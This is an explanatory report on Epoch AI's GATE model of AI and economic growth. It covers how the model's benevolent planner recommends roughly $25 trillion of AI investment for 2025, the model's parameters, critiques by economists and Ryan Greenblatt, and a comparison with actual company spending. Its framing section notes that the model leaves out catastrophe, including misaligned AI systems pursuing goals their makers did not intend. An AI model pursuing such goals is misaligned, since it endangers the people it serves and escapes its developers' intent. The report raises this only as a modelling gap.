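# Investment and acceleration advice from AI growth models that leave out catastrophe

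## How an economic model comes to recommend a level of AI investment

In March 2025, the research organization Epoch AI published GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a set of equations that simulates how AI development and the world economy affect each other. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that GATE's simulations put the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year.

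The model leaves out the possibility that AI causes a disaster. A little economics, most of it older than AI, explains how the model's equations produce a recommended level of AI investment and what kind of claim that recommendation is.

### Growth models, and why AI matters in them

A growth model describes how investment, labor and technology determine an economy's output over time. In the simplest version, people on a farm eat part of each harvest and plant the rest, and the amount they plant determines the size of the next harvest. Economists call the part eaten consumption and the part planted investment. Capital is the machines, tools and buildings that investment pays for.

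In the Solow model, the standard growth theory of the later 20th century, each extra machine adds less output than the one before unless technology improves, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018). A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its second oven but almost nothing from its thirtieth, because it doesn't have enough bakers to use it. Investment can't produce more bakers, or at least not quickly.

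AI could remove that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that labor is an odd input: production depends on it as heavily as on anything else, yet nobody can make more of it by reinvesting output, as they can with machines or energy. Software that does a worker's job would turn labor into something a firm can buy by the rack. To see how much this might matter, they built a deliberately crude model with no technological progress in it. They estimated that hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that saved a fifth of its output and put the money into machines and AI workers would then grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. (The brain estimate carries much of the weight here. Take a figure ten times higher, which is still within the range they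 cite, and growth that fast looks unlikely at the hardware prices of 2023.)

Ideas have the same effect. Any number of factories can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so growth from ideas need not slow the way growth from capital does. If AI workers can also do research, more output pays for more researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

### Joining the economy to something else

An integrated assessment model links an economy to a technical or natural system so that each affects the other. The best-known ones concern the climate. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, described in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017), the economy emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming harms the economy.

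GATE has the same kind of feedback loop, with AI in place of the climate. Money buys chips and better algorithms, which automate tasks that people now do. Automation raises output, and part of the added output goes back into chips and algorithms.

But the loop in DICE feeds damage back into the economy, while the loop in GATE feeds back extra output. DICE's equation for turning warming into lost output is one of the most disputed parts of such models, as Nordhaus concedes, and the studies behind it mostly cover warming only up to 3 °C. Still, it puts a price on emissions. GATE does include constraints that slow AI investment, such as the rising cost of building chip factories quickly, but they only make the investment more expensive or less productive.

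### Who decides, and by what measure

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey opened *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) by asking "how much of its income should a nation save?" GATE's economic module derives from Ramsey's framework and, like it, addresses what should be done. To answer that kind of question, a model needs a decision-maker and a measure of how good each outcome is.

The social planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets all investment to maximize people's welfare, like the head of an island who decides how much grain everyone eats and how much everyone plants. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, uses a "benevolent" planner of this kind. Epoch AI says it does this so that the modelers don't have to guess how the markets for chips and AI will work.

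The planner acts for a representative household, a single average household that stands for everybody. If one islander eats nine loaves and another eats one, the model treats them as if each ate five. This makes the problem solvable but hides who gains and who loses.

Welfare comes from consumption, and each extra bit of consumption adds less welfare than the last. A thousand dollars means more to a family living on $5,000 a year than to one living on $500,000. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly this added welfare shrinks as consumption grows. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000. At higher values, each doubling adds less welfare than the one before.

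The planner also discounts future welfare, giving it less weight the further off it is. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a good meal 35 years from now counts for half as much as the same meal today. Ramsey thought this "ethically indefensible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), economists have mostly disagreed with him since, while philosophers have mostly agreed.

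The dispute has large practical consequences. In one set of DICE runs, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduced, the carbon tax that maximized welfare started at around $30 per ton under conventional assumptions about future generations. When Nordhaus gave those generations substantially more weight in the measure of welfare and kept the model's physics and economy the same, the best tax was six to eight times higher.

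Last, there are externalities, which are benefits or harms that fall on people other than those who decide on an activity. For example, a tannery that pollutes a river harms the town downstream, and a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbor's orchard. Private firms tend to ignore such effects, while a social planner by definition accounts for them, provided that they appear in the model's equations. GATE has an optional setting, the R&D wedge, for one positive externality. Research by one AI developer benefits others, so developers do less of it than would be best for everyone. The wedge lowers the return to research spending to mimic firms that capture only part of the benefit. Research can also harm others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of new ideas that make it easier to extract and burn fossil fuels, where the market may do too much research.

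### Three readings of the same number

Once a computer has solved the planner's problem, people can interpret the answer in three ways. They can read it as a forecast that the world will invest this much, or as a conditional statement that a planner with this measure of welfare would invest this much if the model's assumptions hold. They can also read it as a recommendation that the world ought to invest this much.

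The $25 trillion figure was wrong as a forecast for 2025, but Epoch AI never offered it as one. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as "conditional forecasts" that do not represent its own expectations, and it trusts the broad patterns more than the quantities. The model's launch page, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), is a bit looser. It has the phrase "GATE predicts" above a passage on enormous AI investments. Further down the page, Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions and admits that it is unrealistic for a fifth of world output to go to AI at once.

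Some of the looseness between forecast and recommendation comes from the method. Nordhaus runs DICE once with no climate policy and once with the best policy, so a reader can compare what might happen with what would be best. GATE's default run shows only the planner's best path, which has to serve both as the simulation of the future and as the standard for judging the present. Economists justify using one path for both because, under ideal conditions with full competition and no externalities, profit-seeking firms would invest what a planner would choose. When real investment falls far short of the planner's, the gap could mean either that the model is wrong about the world or that people are investing too little.

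An invented example shows how easy it is to slip into the second explanation. A village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. An engineer proposes an irrigation canal and calculates that every sack spent on it this year will add five sacks to next year's harvest. She assumes that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to the villagers, and that they care about next year as much as this one. Under those assumptions, the best plan is to spend 40 sacks on the canal, eat 60 now and eat 300 next year. The arithmetic is correct, and the claim is only that this plan is best if the assumptions hold.

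The engineer's summary for the village council reads, "Optimal canal investment is 40 sacks." The village currently spends two, so a councillor says it is underinvesting by 38. That is advice, though it sounds like the same finding. The engineer used "optimal" to mean the highest score on a particular measure, given particular assumptions, but the council takes it to mean what the village should do. Because the word stayed the same, the meaning changed without anyone having to argue for it.

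Now suppose the canal would run beneath an old dam, and digging it might bring the dam down on the village. The engineer knows this but has no equation for it, so her answer is 40 sacks whether the chance of a collapse is zero or one in five.

Potlogea and Ho take the same step as the councillor, but more carefully. They admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and say they can't pin down why its investment figures are so far above real ones. They still conclude that the results should move people at least somewhat toward thinking current AI investment is "suboptimally low", and add in parentheses that this needs weighing against the negative externalities of AI development. "Suboptimally low" belongs to the third reading, and the dam corresponds to the externalities they mention in parentheses.

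### What it means to leave catastrophe out

In this report, a catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that kills or permanently disempowers most people. It could come from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), accident or misuse. A model leaves out catastrophe when every path the planner can choose ends in survival and higher consumption.

GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, leaves out catastrophe. In its equations, the human workforce grows at a constant rate however much AI the planner builds, and the household goes on consuming forever. More AI can raise output by automating more tasks, but no equation allows it to injure anyone. The planner can still overspend on AI, but the penalty is that the household gives up present consumption it would have enjoyed more than the later gains.

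Any uncertainty in GATE is similarly mild. An optional setting makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate. For instance, they might put a 50 percent chance on automation stopping at half of all tasks. Investors do face the risk that AI will disappoint, and allowing for it reduces investment in the model, but it has little in common with the risk that AI will work and then kill people.

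A modeler working in the Ramsey tradition can include catastrophe, usually as a yearly chance of disaster. Ramsey's own model assumed a future that was certain and endless, but economists have been adding the risk of individual or social extinction since a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as the first of many.

### Before GATE

Later modeling built on two pieces of work from 2023. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. He measured progress in effective compute, the computation available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, and modeled a feedback loop in which partly capable AI speeds up the research and economic growth that lead to better AI. In his median simulation,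 the transition took about three years. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, as it recounts in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Erdil and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI, published their review of explosive growth the same year. One of the nine objections they considered was that AI might prove hard to align. They reasoned that firms would hold back systems they could not trust or keep people in charge of them, so fewer tasks would be automated, but they judged this unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They therefore treated misalignment as a drag on output. They mentioned disaster in their definition of explosive growth, which requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent so that a quick rebound after a crash does not count.

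Davidson acknowledged the gap more bluntly, listing among his framework's limitations that it could not predict whether "AI kills us all if it's not aligned". The omission did limited harm for his purpose because he was estimating how fast AI would advance. His framework also had no planner choosing how much to invest, so he set the growth of spending himself. For example, once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, human investment in hardware research rises by about 17 percent a year, a rate he based partly on American defense and space research after the Second World War.

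GATE uses much of Davidson's model, including effective compute, the gradual automation of tasks and an AI workforce that investment can enlarge. Epoch AI also took its default figure for the returns to hardware research from Davidson. The largest change is that a Ramsey planner chooses the level of investment within the model, which Davidson had entered as an input.

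## How GATE decides how much to invest in AI

Epoch AI gave GATE a planner partly because of problems with the fixed spending rules in Davidson's model. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, explained in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* that those rules gave unreasonable decisions at extreme settings and couldn't be used to work out, for example, how much people should invest if they think full automation has a 10 percent chance of working. GATE's planner instead finds the plan that maximizes welfare under each new set of assumptions.

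In every simulated year, the planner divides the world's output among five uses: consumption, AI chips (with their factories and data centers), research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital. The planner also divides the available computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones. The model's other equations calculate how those choices affect later output.

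### Money buys effective compute

AI researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Epoch AI bases its starting price of computation on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs around $40,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over a year, that is roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI calculates effective compute by multiplying physical computation by a software efficiency factor, which starts at 1 in 2025. If new algorithms halve the computation needed to train a given system, the factor rises to 2, which has the same effect as doubling the speed of every chip in the world. A better chip design improves only the chips that factories make afterward.

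Research spending raises both kinds of efficiency. The same equation, with different numbers, covers each:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

θ (theta) is a constant that makes the equation match the pace of progress in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 27.5 percent a year for chips and 70 percent for software. λ (lambda) controls how much faster progress goes when the planner spends more. At the default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent, and multiplying it by ten speeds it up by 38 percent. φ (phi) makes progress harder the further it has gone. With the default for software in *GATE*, the technical paper, each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about a fifth. Progress also fades as it nears a ceiling, which by default lies 100,000 times above the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times above it for software.

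Epoch AI based the value of λ on data from Stockfish, a chess program. This was the best data it had on how extra researchers speed up software, and it gave a figure of about 0.4. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35, because some of any extra money goes into higher prices rather than more research, and used the result for both AI software and chips.

The planner can also just buy more chips, but buying them quickly is expensive. Let x be the number of chips the planner adds in a year, as a fraction of all the AI chips in the world. At the default settings, the bill is

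((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

times what the whole existing stock would cost at list price. Adding half as many chips as already exist therefore costs 1.9 times the price of the stock, instead of 0.5 times. Adding as many as already exist costs 10 times the price of the stock, and adding twice as many costs 78 times.

The 2 inside the brackets is a time in years and is supported by decent evidence. In a study of 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020, the time from construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The 4 is the adjustment-cost exponent, which Epoch AI chose by judgment. Epoch AI uses the standard exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, but it reasoned that chips must be substantially harder to scale up because their supply chain depends on specialized machines and materials, and it settled on a range of 3 to 5 for them.

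GATE also assumes that 30 percent of the world's AI chips wear out each year, so the planner has to replace that many before the stock can grow. Epoch AI took this rate from failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

### Effective compute automates tasks

Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running the trained systems (inference) determines how much of each task gets done. The two are partly interchangeable because a system that works on a problem for longer can sometimes match one with more training. At GATE's default settings, this makes a training run count as about 300 times larger than it is.

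In its GATE model, Epoch AI ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI. AI can do the first 10 percent in 2025, and no more until training reaches about 10^30.5 effective FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5.

The default of 10^36.5 comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with biological benchmarks, such as the computing power of the human brain and the computation that evolution performed. Epoch AI took a rough central estimate from her distribution and lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. The default is about 60 billion times the size of Google's Gemini Ultra training run (5 × 10^25 FLOP), the largest Epoch AI knew of when it set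 the model's starting values.

Epoch AI lists this number among the settings that matter most, along with the point at which automation picks up and the returns to research. Erdil argued on the podcast that the requirement can't be much above 10^40, because evolution produced the human brain without using enormously more computation than that. He granted that the comparison is loose, since evolution also had hundreds of millions of years and plenty of real-world data. Even if he is right, his argument only sets an upper limit. The central estimate dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it doesn't reflect what people have since learned about what large AI systems can do.

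The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. Epoch AI admits that it has only weak evidence for where automation begins to pick up. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) complained that Epoch AI had simply assumed the link between compute and automation, which they considered the essential part of the model. They wanted less detail on how money becomes compute and more thought about how compute replaces work.

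They also said they had no idea where the initial 10 percent came from. According to the paper's appendix, computing accounted for about 0.1 percent of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) by the 2000s, and Epoch AI worked backward to find the automated fraction that would produce such a share. The reliability of the 10 percent figure therefore depends on the equations Epoch AI used.

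Once AI can do a task, the planner decides how many "digital workers" to assign to it. Epoch AI defines one digital worker as enough computation to do what one person would do in that task. That is 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, a figure loosely based on reading printed characters, and 10^24 for the hardest, which is somewhat higher than one estimate of the human brain's yearly computation. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year, which could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI were already trained to do it.

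In GATE, larger training runs also make digital workers cheaper on difficult tasks, because a better-trained system needs less running time to get the same result. In a review that Epoch AI commissioned and published, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer argument on this point. The largest models usually cost the most per word they produce, so the saving would have to come from using fewer words. He was otherwise very favorable and recommended publication.

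### Automated tasks raise output

Suppose a restaurant gets a machine that can chop any quantity of vegetables for free. It will serve more meals, but not unlimited meals, because people still have to cook and wait on tables. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and GATE has it built into the equation that combines tasks into a total amount of labor, T:

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Tᵢ is the number of workers, human and digital, on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks from 0 to 1. The important parameter is ρ (rho), which sets how well a surplus of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is below zero, the tasks are complements, so no amount of one can make up for having none of another, just as extra chopped vegetables can't make up for having no cooks.

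Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and the planner puts unlimited digital workers on them. With ρ at its default of −0.65, total labor rises at most 2.9-fold if the people who did those tasks can't move to other work, because the tasks still done by humans limit the total. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, as GATE assumes by default, it rises at most 5.8-fold. With ρ at −5, the most severe bottleneck Epoch AI allows, the limits are only 1.15-fold and 2.3-fold.

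Epoch AI took its value for ρ, −0.65, from a review of American studies by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, roughly averaging the two ends of their range. Those studies measured how easily capital substitutes for labor, whereas ρ in GATE describes how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. The borrowed value may be a reasonable stand-in, but nobody has measured the quantity the model needs. Benzell and Fradkin pointed out that a single ρ also makes every pair of tasks equally substitutable, so trimming hedges can replace driving buses as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it, though they acknowledged that macroeconomists often make this assumption. Golub worried that ρ never changes. An AI system that helps an experienced lawyer this year might replace that lawyer a few years later, and he thought this could alter many of the model's qualitative results.

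Labor then combines with everything else to produce output, Y:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is ordinary capital, which starts at $450 trillion, and F is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. A is general productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The exponents set how much each input matters. By default, α is 0.35, roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and μ is zero, which removes F from the equation.

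With these values, doubling labor while holding capital fixed raises output by 57 percent. In the example where AI does half of all tasks and people move to the other half, output roughly triples with no added capital. Once AI can do every task, the bottleneck disappears, and the planner can double labor and capital together, which doubles output.

### Output goes to consumption or back into investment

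The planner can't spend more than the world produces. In each year,

L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

L is the number of workers, initially 3.6 billion, and c is consumption per worker. The other four terms are investment in chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. Output starts at $110 trillion, based on the World Bank's figure of about $106 trillion for 2023 plus a year of growth at around 3 percent. That is about $30,000 per worker, and every dollar of it invested in AI is unavailable for consumption that year.

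To decide how much of that to give up, the planner picks the plan with the highest value of

∫₀^∞ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

The fraction turns consumption at time t into welfare, the e term discounts that welfare, and the integral adds it up over all future years. The discount rate, β (beta), is 5 percent a year by default. Population growth, g, is 0.25 percent a year and slightly offsets the discount because later years have more people. With both rates, welfare about 15 years from now counts half as much as welfare today.

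η (eta) is relative risk aversion. In a default run the planner faces no risk, so η matters only for comparing poorer years with richer ones. At 1.45, each doubling of consumption adds 27 percent less welfare than the doubling before. If consumption today is 1 and its welfare is 0, then doubling consumption gives a welfare of 0.60, ten times as much consumption gives 1.43, and a hundred times as much gives 1.94. No amount of consumption takes it past 2.22.

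Despite that limit, the planner is willing to sacrifice a lot of consumption now for more later. Cutting consumption by 40 percent for one year lowers welfare by 0.57 units, while a single year of tenfold consumption ten years later adds 0.89 units after discounting. The planner would therefore accept the cut even if the gains lasted only one year, and in GATE they are permanent.

Epoch AI based η on a collection of 2,735 estimates of how willing people are to shift consumption over time. The average for the United States implied a value of about 1.7. Because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift, and the model's households become very rich, Epoch AI chose a lower value of around 1.5, which a well-known model of the American economy also uses. (The default setting is 1.45.)

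The 5 percent discount rate is a round number in the 3 to 7 percent range that developed countries tend to use. But governments apply those rates to money when comparing projects' costs and benefits, and the rates commonly allow for people being richer in the future. GATE applies the 5 percent to welfare, after η has already reduced the value of extra consumption to richer people. Its planner therefore gives less weight to the future than Epoch AI's sources would suggest, which by itself reduces investment.

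### How a computer finds the best plan

Nobody can solve these equations by hand, so Epoch AI uses gradient descent. The program starts with a guess at the best plan for the whole future, simulates the resulting economy and calculates total welfare. It then calculates how a slight change to each decision would affect that total, adjusts all the decisions a little in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats until further changes make almost no difference.

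Each year, a plan divides output into five shares and computing power into two. Each set of shares must add up to 100 percent, so the program has to choose only five numbers a year, or 800 over the 160 years it plans for. It reports only the first 80 years. It includes the rest because a computer can't add up welfare forever, and a planner who thought the world ended in year 80 would stop investing as that date approached. The program doesn't have to search for the best way to spread workers over tasks, because a formula gives it.

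The method can get stuck on a plan that is better than any slight variation of it but worse than something quite different. The appendix to *GATE* still contains a bracketed drafting note suggesting that someone explain how the program avoids this. Elsewhere in the appendix, Epoch AI describes two checks. One solves the problem again using a much cruder plan, with a single set of decisions for each phase of automation, and if the crude plan scores higher, something has gone wrong. The other temporarily replaces the welfare formula at very high levels of consumption, where the original is so flat that the program has trouble detecting which changes would improve the plan. Epoch AI also advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the answer shifts a lot.

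GATE searches for the investment plan with the highest welfare, without adjusting it toward what people actually do. Epoch AI acknowledges that investment in the first simulated years can therefore differ greatly from real investment.

### Which assumptions raise investment, and which lower it

The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and how much compute that will take. Real investors can't be sure of either. The planner also has perfect foresight about everything else in the model, including how fast chips and software will improve. With that knowledge, it makes sense to pay for data centers years before they earn anything, because the payoff is certain to come. (The optional uncertainty setting and the R&D wedge are both off by default.)

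GATE leaves out robots, so an AI system with enough training can lay bricks or change a hospital bed at no cost beyond the computation. Epoch AI concedes on its launch page, *GATE*, that AI would probably need extra equipment for such work. Leaving out that equipment makes full automation cheaper, and therefore makes AI a better investment. Several other omissions have the same effect: AI developers never run short of training data, no law reserves a job for humans, and people who lose their work to AI take up a new task at once and do it as well as anyone.

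Other assumptions reduce investment. The fourth power in the cost of adding chips probably does the most to limit a sudden build-up, because it makes each additional chip in the same year cost more than the last. Task bottlenecks limit the value of partial automation.

The third brake is that general productivity, the A in the output equation, never rises. In the model, AI can add workers to the economy, but it can't discover a cheaper battery or a better way to run a factory. Many economists think discoveries like these are one of the main ways AI could speed up growth, and Epoch AI says that leaving them out may make the results too conservative. GATE leaves them out partly because, with rising productivity, many settings would produce growth so explosive that future consumption had no limit, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

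These assumptions bias the results by different amounts, so counting those on each side is a poor guide to the overall bias. Some also depend on one another. The lack of robots, for instance, would matter much less if the planner expected AI to design and build them cheaply, but GATE doesn't allow for that kind of discovery either.

### Ryan Greenblatt's review

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks GATE's results are too tame, while most economists who object to the model think they are too dramatic. In a review that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how the model handles AI earning money that then pays for more chip factories. But he considered some of its assumptions "fatal" because in effect they ignore AI that outperforms people in speed or quality. He had spent about three hours on the paper, skimming parts of it, and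 said several times that he wasn't sure what the model included, but the equations mostly support his criticism.

GATE includes only tasks that people can do. More training lets AI do more of these tasks and do them more cheaply. Once AI can do all of them, further training has no value and the planner stops paying for it. Epoch AI accepts that this is unrealistic and warns that the model probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and beyond.

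Greenblatt also asked whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories, or eventually bypass today's supply chain through something like nanotechnology. GATE uses the same formula for adding chips however capable AI becomes, so the two-year timescale and fourth power that apply to the chip industry of 2025 would also apply if AI could do superhuman engineering.

Greenblatt's other main concern was how GATE models research. Its equation for progress in chips and software includes spending but not the ability of the researchers, so AI can speed up research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. Greenblatt takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and get much faster at it. He also noted that the model sets aside no computing power for research experiments, although he believed AI companies were using more for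 those than for training or useful work.

GATE is far from allowing a sudden burst of this kind. For software to become a hundred times more efficient in one year, progress would have to be about 6.6 times as fast as in 2025. With λ at 0.14, and ignoring the terms that make progress harder, research spending would need to rise roughly 700,000-fold, from $5 billion to about 30 times the world's annual output. Potlogea and Ho therefore say that a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without more chips or a much larger economy, can't happen in GATE.

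Erdil defended the choice on the Future of Life Institute podcast. GATE treats research like any other work, and he said any alternative would need its own assumptions, such as how early AI takes over research compared with the rest of the economy. He also doubted that automating AI research would achieve much by itself. If recent software progress came largely from having more computing power for experiments, a shortage of chips would soon limit what a million extra AI researchers could do. This is a serious argument, but it is an empirical claim, and users who disagree with it can't enter their own view. Greenblatt tried the online version and found that even the 95th-percentile scenario, near the fast end of what Epoch AI considers plausible, was much slower than his median expectation. He suspected that no change to the settings would close the gap.

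Benzell and Fradkin had the opposite reaction. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, and they put the chance of that at around one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho also consider such growth extremely unlikely, but they take the model's broader results seriously, partly because it has drawn criticism from both sides. That inference is weak, because the two sides object to different equations. Both could be right, since AI might improve its own software far faster than GATE allows while robots take decades to catch up.

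## Why the answer for 2025 is $25 trillion, and how it compares with real spending

GATE's planner starts spending heavily in the first simulated year, long before AI earns much. In March 2025, Epoch AI wrote on the model's launch page, *GATE*, that investment in computing power could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development as a whole. In June, Potlogea and Ho put the figure for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output.

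The planner pays for this by investing less in ordinary capital. GATE also makes rapid expansion very expensive, so some of the $25 trillion covers the added cost of expanding quickly, and the total would buy much less hardware than it seems to.

The growth results are just as extreme. In the default run, the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year (explosive growth) once it can do 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to see effects this large so far from full automation.

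A rough calculation with GATE's default numbers makes the result less mysterious. Suppose AI goes from doing 10 percent of tasks to doing 30 percent, digital workers are plentiful, and the people they displace move to other work. Total labor then rises by about 90 percent and output by about 50 percent, even with no new capital. If that takes two years, the economy grows by 23 percent a year, which is also the model's figure for 2027. (The exact match is partly luck.)

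Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure "far too aggressive to be plausible". It also depends on the investment figure, because at the default settings the largest training run has to grow about 200-fold in effective compute before AI can do anything beyond the first 10 percent of tasks. The planner gets there quickly by spending trillions of dollars. Nobody spent trillions in 2025, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether GATE is right about automation.

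### What a year's head start is worth

Potlogea and Ho explain the $25 trillion mainly by the value of full automation. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that if work were fully automated, so it could make sense to spend a great deal to get there sooner.

Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and is ten years away. If extra investment brings it forward by a year, the world gains one more year of the benefits, about ten years from now. At GATE's discount rate of 5 percent, the value today is

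50 × e^(−0.05 × 10) = 50 × 0.61 ≈ $30 trillion

By this calculation, the planner should be willing to pay up to $30 trillion now for a one-year speed-up, or up to $18 trillion if full automation is 20 years away.

This calculation gives the right order of magnitude, but it values arriving a year early without showing that $30 trillion would be enough to bring the date forward by a year. It also treats wages as new output. If AI takes over work that people were paid $50 trillion to do, and those people then do nothing, the world produces no more than before. A company could still profit by collecting the wages, but a social planner only cares about total output. In GATE, output does rise, because the displaced workers do something else and digital workers keep multiplying. Doubling the supply of labor would add about $63 trillion a year, so $50 trillion may be too low.

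Apart from the 5 percent discount, the calculation also counts a dollar in a rich future as equal to a dollar now, whereas in GATE it is worth less. With relative risk aversion at 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37 cents to people who consume twice as much as people do today, which would shrink the $30 trillion to about $11 trillion. Finally, the calculation assumes that full automation is certain to come and that getting it sooner does no harm.

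Epoch AI had already published a more careful version in 2024, in an appendix to an article on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030. In this version, consumption stays flat until full automation arrives and then becomes infinite. That sounds absurd, but the welfare formula has a ceiling, and a tenfold rise in consumption would already achieve 90 percent of the possible gain. The appendix then works out how much a household would give up, every year until automation, to have it in 20 years rather than 30. The share of consumption it would keep is

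((1 − w^21) / (1 − w^31))^(1/(η − 1))

Here w is the weight on next year's welfare compared with this year's, and η is relative risk aversion. Epoch AI used a discount rate of 2 percent, so w is 0.98, and its formula implies an η of 2. The household gives up 26 percent of its consumption, which comes to about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States. Epoch AI called the assumptions aggressive and offered the result only to illustrate why huge early investments might make sense.

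The same formula gives an even larger sacrifice with GATE's defaults. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent cuts the sacrifice from 26 to 17 percent, because the household cares less about the future. But lowering relative risk aversion to 1.45 then doubles it to 34 percent, because the household minds less about being poor now and rich later. A planner with these preferences will make large sacrifices for any investment that reliably brings full automation closer. The formula assumes that such an investment exists, but in GATE that depends on the other equations.

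### What AI companies spend

Actual spending has grown very fast, but it is still far below the planner's. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most investment in AI infrastructure. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' forecasts. None of the companies had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and capacity plans.

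| Year | Capital spending, five companies | As a share of US GDP | How many times larger $25 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 161 |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 111 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 66 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 33 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 23 |

The comparison is rough. The totals include some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out the salaries of AI researchers, which GATE would count as research spending, and spending by other companies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four firms that rent out computing power added about $38 billion in 2025. Even if the true total for 2025 was twice what the five companies spent, GATE's figure would still be more than 30 times as large.

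The shares of GDP should also be read with care, because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by US output. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking lower, at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The build-out is big on either measure. For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter.

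GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in the first year. The five companies would pass that level in 2032 if they hit the estimate for 2027 and then doubled their spending every year.

### Why investors might hold back

Epoch AI expected some of this gap. Its technical paper, *GATE*, warned that the planner might give the model a "substantial upward bias", since real companies don't capture all the benefits of their research. The R&D wedge is meant to correct for this. A wedge of 10 makes the planner act as if only a tenth of each research budget had any effect.

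When Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of 10, investment in 2025 barely changed. They concluded that uncaptured benefits were unlikely to be the full story. That may be true, but the test is weaker than it looks. Research spending has steeply diminishing returns in GATE, so a budget that is only a tenth as large still buys 72 percent as much progress. A wedge of 10 should therefore lower the return on an extra research dollar by only 28 percent, whereas a company that really captured a tenth of the benefits would see its return fall by 90 percent. The wedge also doesn't apply to buying chips. (The formula that Epoch AI printed for the wedge leaves out a division by 10 and, taken literally, would raise the return to research. The surrounding text describes the opposite effect, so this is probably a slip.)

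Investor uncertainty makes more difference. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI would never get past 30 percent of tasks, and an equal chance that it could eventually do all of them. The two possibilities look identical until AI reaches 30 percent, so the planner has to commit a lot of money before finding out which is true. With both this uncertainty and the wedge included, investment in 2025 falls from 24 percent of GWP to about 15 percent.

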